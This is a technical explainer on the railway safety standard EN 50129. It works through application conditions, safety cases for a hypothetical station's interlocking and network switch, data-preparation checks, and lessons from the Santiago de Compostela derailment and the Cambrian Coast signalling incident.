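Clause 5.3.13 lists six faults that make conditions harder to handle than necessary. The table gives an invented example of each for the actuator.

| Fault | Bad version | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| It only describes the product | "The actuator uses 40 watts." | Move the figure to the data sheet. |
| Better design would make it unnecessary | "Do not plug the green lamp into the red lamp's socket." | Give the sockets different shapes and delete the condition. |
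| Information is missing | "Set a suitable lamp current." | "Use only lamp type L1 and set the lamp current to 0.5 A." |
| Compliance is impossible or unreasonable | "A technician must start a self-test every 30 minutes." | "The interlocking must send a self-test command at least every 30 minutes." |
| The user cannot tell what it means | "Verify the configuration data independently where appropriate." | "A person who did not prepare the data must compare the signal number and lamp type with the approved signalling plan." |
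| Users believe they have applied it but have not | Project record: "Closed. The interlocking supports self-tests." | Project record: "Closed. In a 24-hour test of software version 3.2, every actuator received a command at least every 30 minutes." |

The standard presents the list mainly as advice on saving effort, which is fair for the first fault. Including the power consumption in a list of conditions is harmless in itself, but a reviewer who has just ticked off 50 such entries may give the next line less attention than it needs.

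Unclear wording is more dangerous because several people can read the same sentence differently and all believe they have complied. In the bad version of the configuration data condition, one engineer may take "independently" to mean a second person, while another checks their own work a day later. "Where appropriate" lets a project skip the check. The repaired version names the person who checks, the data to be checked and the document to compare them with, and an auditor can ask to see the result.

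The condition in the last row was worded adequately but closed incorrectly. An interlocking may support self-tests but never send the command, perhaps because someone has switched the function off. The original record would satisfy a reader who only checks that every condition has an entry. The repaired record identifies a software version and a result, so later engineers can also see when they need to repeat the test.

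### Conditions that nobody takes over

Even a clear condition has no effect if its receiver never accepts it. This issue came up in the investigation of a derailment that killed 80 people near Santiago de Compostela, Spain, on 24 July 2013. A work-related telephone call had distracted the driver, and the train entered a curve at 191 km/h, where the limit was 80 km/h.

An investigating judge set out provisional findings in the *Auto* (2018) of Xdo. de Instrución N. 3, Santiago de Compostela. The original plan for the line provided for ERTMS/ETCS, the European train control system, up to kilometre 88, beyond the curve. A change to the project moved the end of this protection back by about eight kilometres, to a point before the curve. After that point the line had only the older Spanish system, ASFA, which on this route intervened if a train exceeded 200 km/h or passed a red signal. ASFA did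 not enforce the much lower limit in the curve, so safety there depended on the driver.

The "exported risks", which the infrastructure manager, Adif, was supposed to take over, included derailment through human error. The judge found no evidence that the engineering company Ineco, in its independent safety assessment, had checked whether Adif had understood or accepted these risks. The investigation also found that the signalling subsystem had a safety case but the complete line did not, and that there was no up-to-date hazard log after the line opened.

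The courts did not ultimately treat these omissions as a crime. *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?* (Bustos, 2026) reports that an appeal court acquitted Adif's former safety director in January 2026 and upheld the driver's sentence. Two of the three judges held that no clear rule in 2011 required the additional risk study, and that nobody had proved with near certainty that such a study would have prevented the accident. The third judge dissented, arguing that CENELEC standards did require a risk evaluation before the line opened.

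The case is therefore weak evidence that better paperwork would have saved the train. It does illustrate a gap that remains in clause 5.3.13 of the 2018 edition, which requires every condition to have a named receiver but does not explicitly require the receiver to confirm acceptance. A project can close this gap itself. At station 4, for example, the maintainer could sign for ACT-03 before handover and show where the instruction appears in its manual. The assessor could then ask a technician what they would do after replacing a circuit board.

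## Building the case for a class of sites and for one site

The project at station 4 starts with two finished safety cases, one for the signal actuator and one for the interlocking as a type. The interlocking's supplier has never seen the station's track layout, and the station's engineers have neither the time nor the design documents to analyse the interlocking's processors. The generic application safety case lets each side do its own part, provided that the supplier has also proved the method for turning a layout into a working system.

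### What a generic application adds to a product

The actuator's supplier had to analyse the device without knowing what would command it. Under clause 7.3 of the 2018 edition (NEN text), the supplier of a generic application works with an operating context that depends on the application. For the interlocking, also an illustrative example, this context might be stations on one country's main lines with colour-light signals and speeds of up to 160 km/h. Its supplier can therefore settle some questions that the actuator's supplier had to leave open. For example, if that country's rules require drivers to stop at a dark signal, the interlocking's safety case can cite the rule and close the assumption for every station in the class.

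The stations in a class also share signalling principles, which are rules that hold whatever the layout. For example, a signal may show proceed only if all the points that matter for the route are locked in the right position. For every route r and every set of points p in P(r):

proceed(r) ⇒ position(p) = q(r, p) and p is locked

P(r) is the list of points that matter for route r, and q(r, p) is the position that point p must have for that route. The generic software contains the rule, and the data for each station supply P and q. The supplier can verify the rule once, but this does not show that P is right for station 4.

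Clause 8.1 therefore also requires the supplier to prepare and validate an application design process, with its procedures and tools. Engineers use this process, together with procedures for manufacturing, installation and commissioning, to turn a layout into a working system. The software standards divide the work in the same way. In EN 50128, section 7 covers the generic software and section 8 covers the process for setting its parameters, as the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur explains. The draft of its successor, EN 50716, which the Slovenian institute SIST (2022) published, also has a clause 8 on systems configured by application data.

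Clause 8.1 gives no method for validating a process before a real station has used it. The supplier could run the process on invented layouts, including some at the limits of the class, and plant errors in the data to see which checks find them. In *Driving Efficiency & Resilience to Human Error*, Taylor, Iliasov and colleagues (2019) used planted errors to test SafeCap, a tool that checks interlocking data against signalling principles. On five real layouts, it found all 14 known errors, 12 of them planted. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the errors were typical, a tool that misses almost one error in five would still find all 14 about once in 20 trials. The team also aimed the planted errors at particular principles, so they may not be typical.

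The same trials show why the supplier has to define the limits of the class. SafeCap reported several places where designers had deliberately left out a principle, such as the locking of opposing routes for certain shunting signals in sidings without passenger trains. The generic argument doesn't cover a station with such an exception. The station's engineers can justify the exception in its own safety case or ask the supplier to extend the generic one. Section 5.1 of the technical safety report must fully specify any limits on safe use, so engineers can look for these conflicts before they start work on the data.

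### Tools that can put a fault into the system

At station 4, an engineer fills in a control table, which lists the points, track sections and conflicting routes that the interlocking must check for each route. A program, here called the data compiler, translates the table into the format that the interlocking reads.

Clause 6.3 classifies tools by how their errors can affect safety. The data compiler can affect it directly, because a wrong translation could put a dangerous fault into the system. A simulator for testing the data can affect it only indirectly, because its errors could at most hide a fault introduced elsewhere. The clause lists standard office software among the indirect tools, but a spreadsheet that calculates entries for the control table seems to meet the definition of a direct one. Tools for developing the generic software fall under the software standard.

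For a tool that can directly affect safety, the supplier has to analyse how the tool and the process around it could cause hazards, and derive safety requirements from the analysis. Validation must confirm that the tool meets these requirements and that engineers have used it correctly. In addition, the supplier has to follow one of five techniques:

| Technique | What it involves | Example for the data compiler |
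|---|---|---|
| Verify the output | Tests, analyses and checks with high coverage, capable of detecting the types of error the tool might make | Engineers compare all of station 4's data with the control table and test the result |
| Proven in use | Documented history of successful use, including anomalies and versions, with periodic checks that the tool suits its purpose | The supplier presents records from 25 earlier stations |
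| Analysis and testing | Documented tests of the tool's functions in an identified version, with all discrepancies and any conditions of use | The supplier compiles 200 test layouts and explains every deviation |
| Diversity | A different tool repeats the work, reverses it or checks the result against rules | A second program turns the data back into a control table for comparison with the original |
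| Appropriate SIL | The supplier designs, implements and validates the tool to the necessary level of safety integrity | The supplier develops the compiler to the SIL that its hazard analysis calls for |

How a tool is justified affects who does the work. Every station has different data, so if the case relies on verifying the tool's output, every project has to repeat that verification. For a tool that is proven in use, tested or developed to a SIL, the supplier can present most of the evidence once, in the generic case, and renew it when the tool changes. Diversity needs a second program and a comparison at each station, but a computer can do most of this work.

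Clause 6.3 also recommends tools that pass data to each other automatically, since people make mistakes when they copy results by hand. It advises considering whether the tools will remain available for the system's lifetime. If no computer can still run the compiler in 20 years, Station 4's data will be of little use to an engineer who wants to add a siding then. The 2026 edition has updated requirements on tools, so a supplier working to it should check whether the same five techniques still apply.

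### The two halves of the specific case

For each half of the specific application safety case, application design and physical implementation, clause 7.4 requires three items of evidence:

| Half | Required evidence | Example at station 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Application design | The inputs describe the railway correctly and accurately | A site survey and a signed check of the control table against the signalling plan |
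| Application design | The design and deployment processes put the correct data into the system | The interlocking reports the same checksum as the approved data file |
| Application design | The data, the design and the deployment process comply with the application conditions of the generic products or application | Signed checklists for condition ACT-02, the independent check of the actuators' configuration data |
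| Physical implementation | Manufacturing and installation records comply with those conditions | Cable records show that no lamp circuit is longer than the actuator allows |
| Physical implementation | All results of data preparation, including analyses and tests | Test results for every route on a simulator |
| Physical implementation | Correct manufacture and installation, with tests on site and commissioning | Staff compare each signal with the drawings and watch it respond |

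The results of data preparation belong to the second half, which is slightly surprising because most engineers would class data preparation as design. A project that splits the work between two companies should decide early which company delivers these results.

If the halves need separate approvals, they become two safety cases, each with the usual six parts. For example, a railway might want to approve the design before it closes the station for a week to replace the old equipment. If the halves don't need separate approvals, the project can merge them into one case and adapt its structure.

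The station's case can leave out whatever the generic application safety case already covers. For station 4, this includes the interlocking's architecture, the analysis of hardware faults and the validation of the generic software. The project refers to the generic case for these and has to state in Part 5 which version of the interlocking the generic case covers. One of the two cases must justify the configuration process. If the supplier left this justification out of the generic case, every station's case has to include its own, and the generic case loses much of its benefit.

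### From track plan to commissioning

Suppose station 4 has two platform tracks that join into a single line, and a siding next to platform 1. Signal 12 controls the route from platform 1 over points 21 to the single line. Points 23 lead out of the siding and must be in the normal position while a train uses the route, to keep a runaway wagon from rolling into the side of the train. Engineers call this flank protection.

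The work begins with a survey, because an old plan may show a siding that the railway removed years ago. The application engineer then fills in the control table from the signalling plan and makes a typing error:

| Route from signal 12 | Points in the route | Points for flank protection |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling plan | 21 normal | 23 normal |
| Control table | 21 normal | **32** normal |

If a typing error puts 32 instead of 23 in P(r), the interlocking will clear signal 12 without checking points 23, so a wagon could roll out of the siding and hit the train. It will also command points 32, at the other end of the station, to move for a route that doesn't use them. Taylor and colleagues use this kind of error to show how a mistake in one part of the data can move points under a train somewhere else. The generic software has no fault, because it correctly applies its rule to the points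 listed in the data.

A second engineer should catch the error by comparing the control table with the signalling plan before anyone compiles the data. Some later checks cannot find it. Checking the compiled data against the control table shows no difference, because both contain 32, and a second compiler would produce the same data from the same table. A simulator test can also pass if the tester takes the expected result from the control table. Even a tester who works from the plan will miss the error if points 23 are already in the normal position. The test has to begin with points 23 in the wrong position and confirm that the interlocking moves them before it clears the signal.

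*Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) describes a Belgian practice in which the expert who wrote the data also tests it. The engineer in charge of the project then reviews the data, and the team must fix every anomaly before commissioning. An expert who misread the plan could easily repeat the mistake in the test, so the review is more valuable for catching this kind of error.

Nobody can test every situation. If station 4 has 8 sets of points with two positions each and 30 track sections that are either free or occupied, there are 2³⁸ combinations, or about 275 billion. Testing each combination once, at one test per second, would take about 8,700 years, and testing different orders of events would take longer still.

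SafeCap avoids this problem by proving properties of the data instead of trying out situations. Let I(s) mean that state s of the station satisfies a signalling principle. The tool tries to prove, for each kind of step that the data allow:

I(s) and s → s′ ⇒ I(s′)

If the station starts in a safe state and no step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one, the principle always holds. The work grows with the number of kinds of step, not the number of states. The largest layout that Taylor and colleagues report has 220 routes, and checking it took 192 seconds. The tool reports an error whenever it can't complete a proof, so an error may be a false alarm.

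Such proofs often cover interlockings, according to a retrospective by Haxthausen and Lecomte. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (2021) reports 20 commercial applications of SafeCap in live signalling projects. Some of the reported violations were errors that engineers had to correct. In other cases the data were safe, but for reasons that someone changing them later would probably overlook. The checks run automatically, but a formal methods expert and an experienced signalling engineer still do some of the work manually.

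SafeCap would find the wrong points number at station 4 only if its principles included flank protection and someone had entered the layout from the signalling plan. If the layout came from the faulty control table, the tool would have nothing to compare the number with.

The project must also consider neighbouring interlockings. In the five trial layouts, Taylor and colleagues found interlockings that set routes at the request of a neighbouring interlocking without making any checks of their own. This was safe as long as the neighbour made the checks first. If station 4 relies on its neighbour in this way, the project should write an application condition for the people who maintain the neighbour's data.

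Once the data have passed, the installers connect the equipment. They might swap the cables of signals 12 and 14, which no check of the data could reveal. During site tests, one person therefore commands each signal from the control room while another stands at the track and reports which lamp lights. The project team adds the results to the safety case, the independent assessor completes the report, and the duty holder decides on acceptance.

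### What the first station contributes

Suppose station 4 is the first to use the generic interlocking. According to clause 8.1, the duty holder accepts the generic application together with this first specific application. An assessor can examine the generic case earlier, but the duty holder responsible for incorporating or using the system has to accept it, and no such duty holder exists until a railway orders the interlocking. Station 4 is also the first real site where the configuration process is used. The first customer takes on some risk, because a serious problem in the generic case could delay the station's opening.

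Like the actuator, the interlocking may then need safety qualification tests, whose length depends on how new and complex the system is. Clause 5.3.12 allows the station to enter service during the tests, before final approval. The station may not operate with full responsibility for safety until the tests are complete. Before the station enters service, the project must record the restrictions that control any remaining hazards. At station 4, these might include a lower speed limit and a staff member who confirms the position of the points. After the tests, a statement records the conditions for operating the system and whether its approval is provisional or final.

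The tests provide little evidence about the rates of rare failures. If 20 actuators run for three months without wrongly lighting a green lamp, this shows with 95% confidence only that the rate of this failure is below about 7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for each actuator. The target of 10⁻⁹ is about 70,000 times stricter. The tests are more useful for finding mistaken assumptions, which usually show up much sooner.

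Where the findings go depends on what caused them:

- If vibration from passing trains loosens a connector in the actuator, the evidence belongs in the actuator's generic product safety case, because the same could happen at any station.
- If station 4's engineers misunderstood a column of the control table, the supplier should correct the procedure and update the generic application safety case.
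- If an installer damaged one cable, only station 4's own case needs the information.

As with the actuator, the supplier and the project add this evidence in later editions of the safety cases. A finding that requires a new design also starts the modification procedure.

Under clause 5.3.12, a specific safety case may refer to another specific case to avoid repeating tests. Station 5's safety case can therefore cite station 4's results for the behaviour of the interlocking in service, even though no railway can cross-accept station 4's safety case as a whole. The project still has to prepare and check station 5's own data. Projects under the 2026 edition need to check its updated rules on these tests.

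### What a regulator looks for

The *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case*, issued by Ireland's Commission for Railway Regulation (CRR) in February 2021, treats applying EN 50129 and its companion standards as current best practice. Projects may build on generic safety cases, but only an application-specific case can support permission to place a system in service.

Clause 7.4 of EN 50129 allows a specific case to drop sections that don't apply. CRR asks applicants to keep every section heading and briefly explain why any omitted section is not relevant. This adds a page or two but lets the reader tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. The applicant must also have an expert review the safety case for completeness and plausibility, and submit the documented review with the case.

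Several items on the checklist would be easy to apply to station 4:

- The project has to identify precisely what the case covers, including positions on the network and version numbers where relevant.
- If the case refers to the safety plan instead of repeating it, the reference must state what the project has achieved, not what it intends to do.
- The project must account for every application condition from related safety cases, as under EN 50129.
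- Test reports must cover correct operation, the reaction to simulated faults, and behaviour at and beyond the environmental limits.

CRR classes these tests as safety qualification testing and notes that projects typically perform them during type, series or commissioning tests. EN 50129 uses the same term for tests under operational conditions. An Irish project should therefore state which tests it means by the term, or the regulator and the supplier may differ on when testing ends.

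A regulator using this checklist is unlikely to spot a mistyped value, such as 32 instead of 23, but it can notice a missing signature on the comparison with the signalling plan. CRR expects projects to keep all documents related to placing the system in service, including the signed sheet, for at least the system's service life plus five years, partly so that they are available to accident investigators.

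## Using a component that has no safety case

At station 4, the interlocking sends commands to the signal actuators through a network switch, a device that passes data between computers. The interlocking and the actuators have safety cases, but the switch does not. The switch, again an illustrative example, is an ordinary industrial model sold mainly to factories. Clause 6.2 of the 2018 edition, in the NEN text, sets out how a supplier can still use such a device in a safety-related system.

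The clause deals with pre-existing items, which already exist and which nobody developed for the current project. It applies to those that have two further properties:

- The item is complex, meaning that no complete, deterministic model of its functions is available, either because nobody can produce one or because the manufacturer doesn't share it.
- The manufacturer did not develop it in accordance with EN 50129, in this edition or an earlier one.

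Monitors, routers, operating systems and personal computers are typical examples. A resistor is not, because engineers can list the ways it fails, and Annex C covers such components. A product developed in compliance with an earlier edition of the standard needs no additional demonstration.

The user of such an item has no evidence to show that the development process kept out systematic faults, or how the design behaves when something breaks. The switch may even have functions the user doesn't know about, such as remote access for the manufacturer. The clause therefore states that proving these items safe is normally too laborious to be worthwhile, but it lists two classes for which reuse can still be efficient.

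### Complete systems and partial equipment

One class consists of complete systems that perform at least one safety-related function and were developed to another safety standard. An example might be an obstacle detector for level crossings, developed to IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. The user has to trace the existing evidence and close any gaps in accordance with EN 50129. For the detector, these gaps could be mostly formal, because its manufacturer may already have a hazard analysis and validated software. For SIL 1 to SIL 4, an independent safety assessment must then confirm that the result complies.

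The other class is equipment that performs only part of a safety-related function. The switch is in this class because it carries a command to the signal but doesn't determine the command. Its manufacturer need not have followed any safety standard. The clause allows such equipment because railways often have no practical alternative. A purpose-built switch could be too expensive, and it might not contain fewer design faults, since a small railway market gives users few opportunities to find them.

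A complete system developed without a safety standard fits neither class. If the obstacle detector were a converted security camera, its supplier would have to produce the safety demonstration from scratch.

### Seven requirements for partial equipment

The table applies the requirements of clause 6.2.3 to the switch.

| Requirement | Example at station 4 |
|---|---|
| 1. Obtain a minimum set of information: functions, interfaces, hardware and software constraints, failure rate, and environmental and other conditions of use | The data sheet gives one failure in 100,000 hours and a range of −40 °C to +70 °C |
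| 2. Identify the equipment, include it in the system definition and put it under configuration control | The safety case names the model, the hardware revision and the firmware version |
| 3. Identify the dangerous ways in which its function can fail | The switch might alter, misdirect, repeat, delay or lose a command |
| 4. Deal with each of these failure modes in one of three ways | The actuator detects them and switches the signal to red |
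| 5. Use the full failure rate if nobody can tell which internal components contribute to the hazard | The calculation uses 10⁻⁵ per hour, not a fraction of it |
| 6. Include the equipment as a black box in design, verification, validation and assessment | The validator disturbs messages at the ports and watches the signal |
| 7. Define a strategy for changes to the product | The project turns off automatic updates |

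For the third requirement, the clause recommends analysing the component's interfaces. Engineers ask what could go wrong at the connectors, without examining what is inside. The alternative is to ask how each internal part could fail, but this is often impossible because the equipment is too complex or its design is secret. For the switch, the interface analysis gives a short list of failures, since only messages go in and out. Each of these failures can be dangerous, even the loss of a message. If the interlocking orders a green signal back to red and the command is lost, the signal stays green.

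### Three ways to deal with a dangerous failure

The supplier can show that the failure **cannot credibly occur** because of the internal architecture, the data structure or inherent physical properties. Suppose the interlocking also reports to a diagnostic computer over an optical fibre that has only a transmitter at the interlocking's end and only a receiver at the other. The diagnostic computer can't send a command back, however its software fails, because it has no light source. The supplier can't make such an argument for the switch, because its memory could hold an old message and send it again. Ten years without a failure would not be enough either, because the clause requires a reason in the design.

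A **complete safety demonstration** at the required SIL is also acceptable, but the manufacturer would have to open its development records and probably repeat much of the work. Few would do this for an order of 30 switches.

In most projects the practical choice is therefore **external detection**. Something outside the component must detect the failure and enforce a safe state in time to meet the safety target. At station 4, the interlocking could add the signal number, a running number, the time and a checksum to every command. The actuator would then check each message:

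- An altered command doesn't match its checksum.
- A misdirected command has the wrong signal number.
- A repeated or delayed command has an old running number or time.
- If commands get lost, the actuator receives nothing valid for two seconds and switches to red.

With a 32-bit checksum, a randomly altered message has a chance of 2⁻³², or about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, of matching by accident. Suppose the switch starts to alter messages at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and the actuator locks the signal at red after the first error it detects. The rate at which it accepts a false command is then roughly:

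10⁻⁵ × 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per hour

Even if the switch failed every hour, the result would be 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, still below the actuator's target of 10⁻⁹. The calculation assumes random errors, but a firmware fault might alter messages in a regular pattern that a particular checksum misses, so the supplier also has to justify the choice of checksum. EN 50129 refers to EN 50159 for safety-related data communication.

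The limit of two seconds needs a justification too. At 160 km/h, a train covers about 89 metres in that time, and a signal that should be red may still be green. When safety depends on an independent check, Annex B requires that detection and reaction together take no longer than the dangerous condition is allowed to last. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the check must also work throughout the system's lifetime, and if it is lost, the system must enter a safe state.

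With this approach, the supplier only has to prove the safety of a small check that it designed itself, rather than that of a component it can't analyse. The check must not depend on the component. If the switch calculated the checksums, it could alter a command and attach a checksum that matched the altered version.

### The full failure rate

Manufacturers usually publish a single failure rate, which includes harmless faults such as a broken status lamp. Engineers might suspect that only one failure in a hundred is dangerous. Under the fifth requirement, they may not use this estimate for a function with a SIL unless they can identify the components responsible.

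The rule matters most when a supplier combines two devices. Suppose two identical industrial computers perform a function with a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and each fails at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The formula for two units, FFR ≈ 2 × FR² × SDT, gives the longest permissible safe down time:

| Failures counted | Rate for each computer | Longest safe down time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour | 1.25 hours |
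| One in a hundred | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | 12,500 hours |

Because the formula squares the failure rate, underestimating the rate by a factor of 100 makes the permissible time 10,000 times longer. A supplier that guessed the rate could then leave a fault undetected for 17 months.

As with the actuator's two channels, the formula leaves out common-cause failures, so the supplier also needs a defence against them, such as different operating systems or an external check.

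### Black boxes and updates

Although the switch is treated as a black box, the tests still include it. The validator examines the whole chain from interlocking to signal with the real switch in place, and the independent assessor's judgement covers it as well.

This evidence applies to the version that the project tested. The manufacturer may issue new firmware or replace a chip without changing the model number, and nobody has to tell the railway, so every project needs a strategy for product changes at all SILs. The project could buy enough spare switches for the station's lifetime, or have the supplier test each new version against the list of failure modes before anyone installs it.

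Turning off automatic updates can delay the response to security threats. A note in clause 6.4 describes the conflict between the fast updates these threats call for and the thorough testing and approval that safety-related software goes through first. External detection makes this conflict easier to manage, because a new firmware version puts less at risk if the actuator catches every dangerous failure of the switch. The supplier still has to check that the new version adds no new kind of failure.

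### The restart on the Cambrian Coast line

An external check that was less independent than its designers believed played a central part in an incident in Wales on 20 October 2017. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch investigated the incident in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (report 17/2019).

The Cambrian lines have no signals beside the track. The radio block centre, a computer at Machynlleth, sends each train its permission to proceed and its speed limits, which the driver reads from a display in the cab. At the time of the incident, signallers entered temporary speed restrictions in a separate system called GEST, a French abbreviation for a workstation that manages temporary signalling. GEST passed the restrictions to the radio block centre and showed on a screen which were in force. In October 2017 there were seven restrictions, all on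 the coast line between Dovey Junction and Pwllheli. They slowed trains near level crossings so that people crossing had enough time to see the trains coming.

The radio block centre stored permanent speed limits in memory that survived a restart, but temporary ones in memory that did not. It restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year, as a safe response to situations its software couldn't resolve, and GEST then had to send the temporary restrictions again. European specifications required SIL 4 for the speed information, but the supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi), had designed GEST to SIL 2. Its designers therefore added a check by the signallers, who compared the screen with a printed list after each restart and let trains run again only if the two matched.

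Just after 23:00 on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted without the temporary speed restrictions. The screen showed all seven as loaded, and GEST enabled the button for resuming service. The signallers resumed service at about 23:19. The next morning, three trains passed over the affected line and none of their drivers reported a problem. At about 10:02, a fourth train approached a level crossing between Barmouth and Llanaber at about 80 km/h, where the restriction was 30 km/h. Its driver then reported a fault with the display.

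Nobody was hurt, but the difference in speed was large. If a person at a crossing can see 200 metres along the track, a train at 30 km/h reaches the crossing 24 seconds after it comes into view, while a train at 80 km/h takes only nine seconds.

### Why the screen was wrong

Hitachi built a replica of the system in France to find out what had happened. The GEST server ran several threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side. One communicated with the signallers' screen and another with the radio block centre. Between them, the "Operation thread" passed on the restrictions and compared what the signallers had entered with what the radio block centre held. When engineers stopped only this thread, they reproduced the failure:

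1. The radio block centre restarts and loses the temporary restrictions.
2. GEST doesn't send them again, because this is the Operation thread's job.
3. The screen receives only changes. None arrive, so it continues to show the restrictions from before the restart.
4. The data links at both ends still work, so their alarms stay silent. No alarm monitors the Operation thread.

RAIB considers a corrupted database the probable cause. GEST stored each restriction in two formats under the same identifier, and in the tests the thread stopped when it could not find a matching pair. The investigators could not confirm the cause because staff had deleted the database and overwritten logs while restoring the service. The failure would have produced a brief error message, but on a screen in an equipment room where nobody normally works.

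A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a shared cause weakened the signallers' check. Suppose GEST fails to send the restrictions after one restart in 1,000, and the screen is wrong equally often. When both failures happen together, signallers can follow the procedure perfectly and still see nothing wrong. If the failures were independent, they would coincide after one restart in a million, or about once in 90,000 years at 11 restarts a year. If a single thread causes both, they coincide about once in 90 years.

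The designers needed two separate data paths, but neither the system requirements nor the software requirements stated this. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and a team in Spain developed the software. RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably did not know about the need for separate paths. The hazard log required the screen always to agree with the radio block centre, but the validation test for this requirement would not have shown whether the screen stayed correct after a software failure.

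### Evidence from an unfinished project

The Cambrian project came under EN 50129:2003, which already had the three kinds of safety case. RAIB does not treat GEST as an item under clause 6.2. The requirements on reusing pre-existing systems came only with the 2018 edition, and GEST was a signalling product with its own SIL.

GEST entered service without a generic product safety case or an equivalent. Ansaldo STS had adapted software from a Spanish high-speed line for two projects, the Cambrian lines and the French high-speed line LGV Est. The Cambrian generic application safety case included a report on GEST. This report relied on documents from the French project and an analysis of the differences. It stated that the French product met its safety requirements but did not mention that the product's design was still unfinished.

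Ansaldo STS then moved the restrictions on the French line to memory that survives a restart. Signallers there had no GEST terminal of their own and would otherwise have had to ask track maintenance staff to verify the restrictions after every restart. The change was meant to avoid this inconvenience, but it also removed the danger. The Cambrian system kept the old memory because Ansaldo STS considered the signallers' check sufficient.

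Four bodies could have noticed a problem:

| Body | What it reviewed | What it did not review or notice |
|---|---|---|
| SNCF, the French client | A document on the whole French train control system, with five points concerning GEST | The later change of memory, which came after this review |
| Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent safety assessor | The Cambrian generic application safety case and SNCF's review | GEST's detailed specifications, which its remit did not ask it to assess critically |
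| Network Rail, the British client | The GEST safety documents, including both sets of requirements | The missing requirement for separate data paths, the unfinished French design and the departure from the normal process |
| The notified body, which checked compliance with European interoperability rules | The train control system | The workings of GEST, which lay outside those rules |

The assessor raised an observation in its most serious category because it had not seen an independent assessment of the French version of GEST. Ansaldo STS replied that no product safety case existed, since SNCF had not required one, and sent SNCF's review instead. The assessor accepted this and closed the observation. If it had left the observation open, the missing safety case would have been more visible to Network Rail's review panel, which might have asked for more evidence.

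According to RAIB, a rigorous product safety case would probably have exposed the faults in the design. This is plausible but hard to prove. Ansaldo STS had already missed the shared thread in both its hazard analysis and its validation of GEST, so its engineers might have missed it again in a better-organised document. A product safety case would have helped more by giving an assessor something complete to examine. It should also have stated the human check as an application condition, which would have given anyone reviewing it reason to ask where the screen got its data.

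Hitachi told the investigators that a product safety case would have been impossible because GEST ran on commercially available hardware and software. Clause 6.2 shows how a safety case can deal with commercial parts, so this argument is harder to sustain for a new product. In a statement that RAIB published alongside the report, the Chief Inspector, Simon French, acknowledged that it can be hard to know how a "black box" works or might fail, particularly if it came off the shelf or from another application.

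### Recommendations and their status

RAIB made five recommendations. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail regulator, follows them up, and its *Responses to RAIB reports 2019* lists four letters on this case. The first, Stewart (2020), covers all five recommendations. The other three, Stewart (2021), Stewart (2023) and Stewart (2024), give the outcome of the four recommendations that were still open after it.

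| Recommendation | Status | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Network Rail should introduce a mandatory procedure for its role as a client of safety-critical software projects | Closed, March 2023 | The industry body RSSB issued a standard, RIS-0745-CCS. Network Rail's licence obliges it to follow this standard or an equivalent |
| 2. Hitachi should review its safety processes | Implemented, December 2020 | Hitachi described changes to its analyses, validation and audits |
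| 3. Network Rail should improve how the industry learns from software failures | Closed, March 2024 | RSSB published case studies, mainly from other industries |
| 4. Network Rail and Hitachi should preserve data after a failure | Implemented, May 2021 | Hitachi wrote instructions for saving data before a restart |
| 5. Hitachi should provide a technical solution that meets SIL 4 | Closed, March 2024 | The radio block centre now keeps temporary restrictions through a restart |

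The first recommendation covers the reuse of previously accepted systems and off-the-shelf products. RAIB also reminded independent assessors to check that a product's earlier application is comparable to the new one, and to understand how thorough another body's review was before relying on it.

There is little published evidence that Hitachi acted on the second recommendation. The regulator asked how Hitachi recorded analyses of degraded operation and used them to prevent future errors, and Hitachi referred to its previous answer, a general description of its procedures. Hitachi also named a guide to cross-acceptance that CENELEC had withdrawn with the 2018 edition of EN 50129. The regulator nevertheless accepted that Hitachi had acted on the recommendation.

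The technical solution is more convincing, because safety after a restart no longer depends on a new upload and a correct display. It has been in use since May 2022, and tests showed that the 2017 failure can no longer occur. Stewart explains that these tests were not a significant part of the case for the software's integrity, because conventional testing cannot guarantee that software works correctly. That case depends on compliance with the software and safety standards. A separate body assessed this compliance before Network Rail's own panels did a final review.

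## Getting an accepted product accepted by another authority

The British assessor of GEST had to decide how far to rely on a French client's review. A second railway faces a similar decision whenever a supplier sells abroad. Clause 3.1.7 in the NEN text of the 2018 edition defines cross-acceptance as the status of a product that one authority has accepted to the relevant standards and that other authorities can accept "without the necessity for further assessment".

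According to the introduction, duty holders and manufacturers want compatible railway systems based on common standards, and therefore need to accept each other's approvals. Clause 8.1 only recommends relying on the existing assessment of a generic product or application, so a second authority can repeat the whole assessment without breaching the standard. The clause rules out cross-acceptance for specific applications.

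This exclusion makes sense because a specific safety case contains evidence about a single site. A second station built from the same drawings still needs its own survey and site tests. Evidence that applies elsewhere, such as the analysis of hardware faults, belongs in the generic cases.

The introduction to the 2026 edition, as published by BSI, still describes cross-acceptance as aimed only at generic products and generic applications, although the wording of clause 8.1 may have changed.

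### The withdrawn guide

A definition that excludes further assessment fits a product that moves to a railway just like the first one. More often, the two railways differ. For that case, suppliers used to have CENELEC's *CLC/TR 50506-1* (2007), an application guide to the 2003 edition. It covers the acceptance of a previously accepted product "in a different environment and/or context". In the guide, the native environment is the setting where the product first gained approval, and the target environment is the new one.

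In the guide, cross-acceptance is a branch of the EN 50126 life cycle that begins after the original approval and has its own phases, plans, documents and approval process. CENELEC assumes that the product already performs reliably and safely in its native environment, and that the target environment is similar enough that the product needs no significant alterations.

The work comes down to these steps:

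1. The supplier describes the native environment, including every assumption behind the first safety case.
2. It describes the target environment in the same terms and lists the differences.
3. For each difference, it shows that the old evidence still holds, or produces new evidence.
4. If analysis can't settle a question, it tests the product in the field.
5. It reports whether the product complies, and the assessor and the authority review the result.

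A product's supplier may have left out application conditions that general laws or standards in its home country made unnecessary. These unwritten assumptions may be false abroad, and nobody will find them by reading the list of conditions. A supplier that plans to export should therefore record them anyway, for example in the hazard log.

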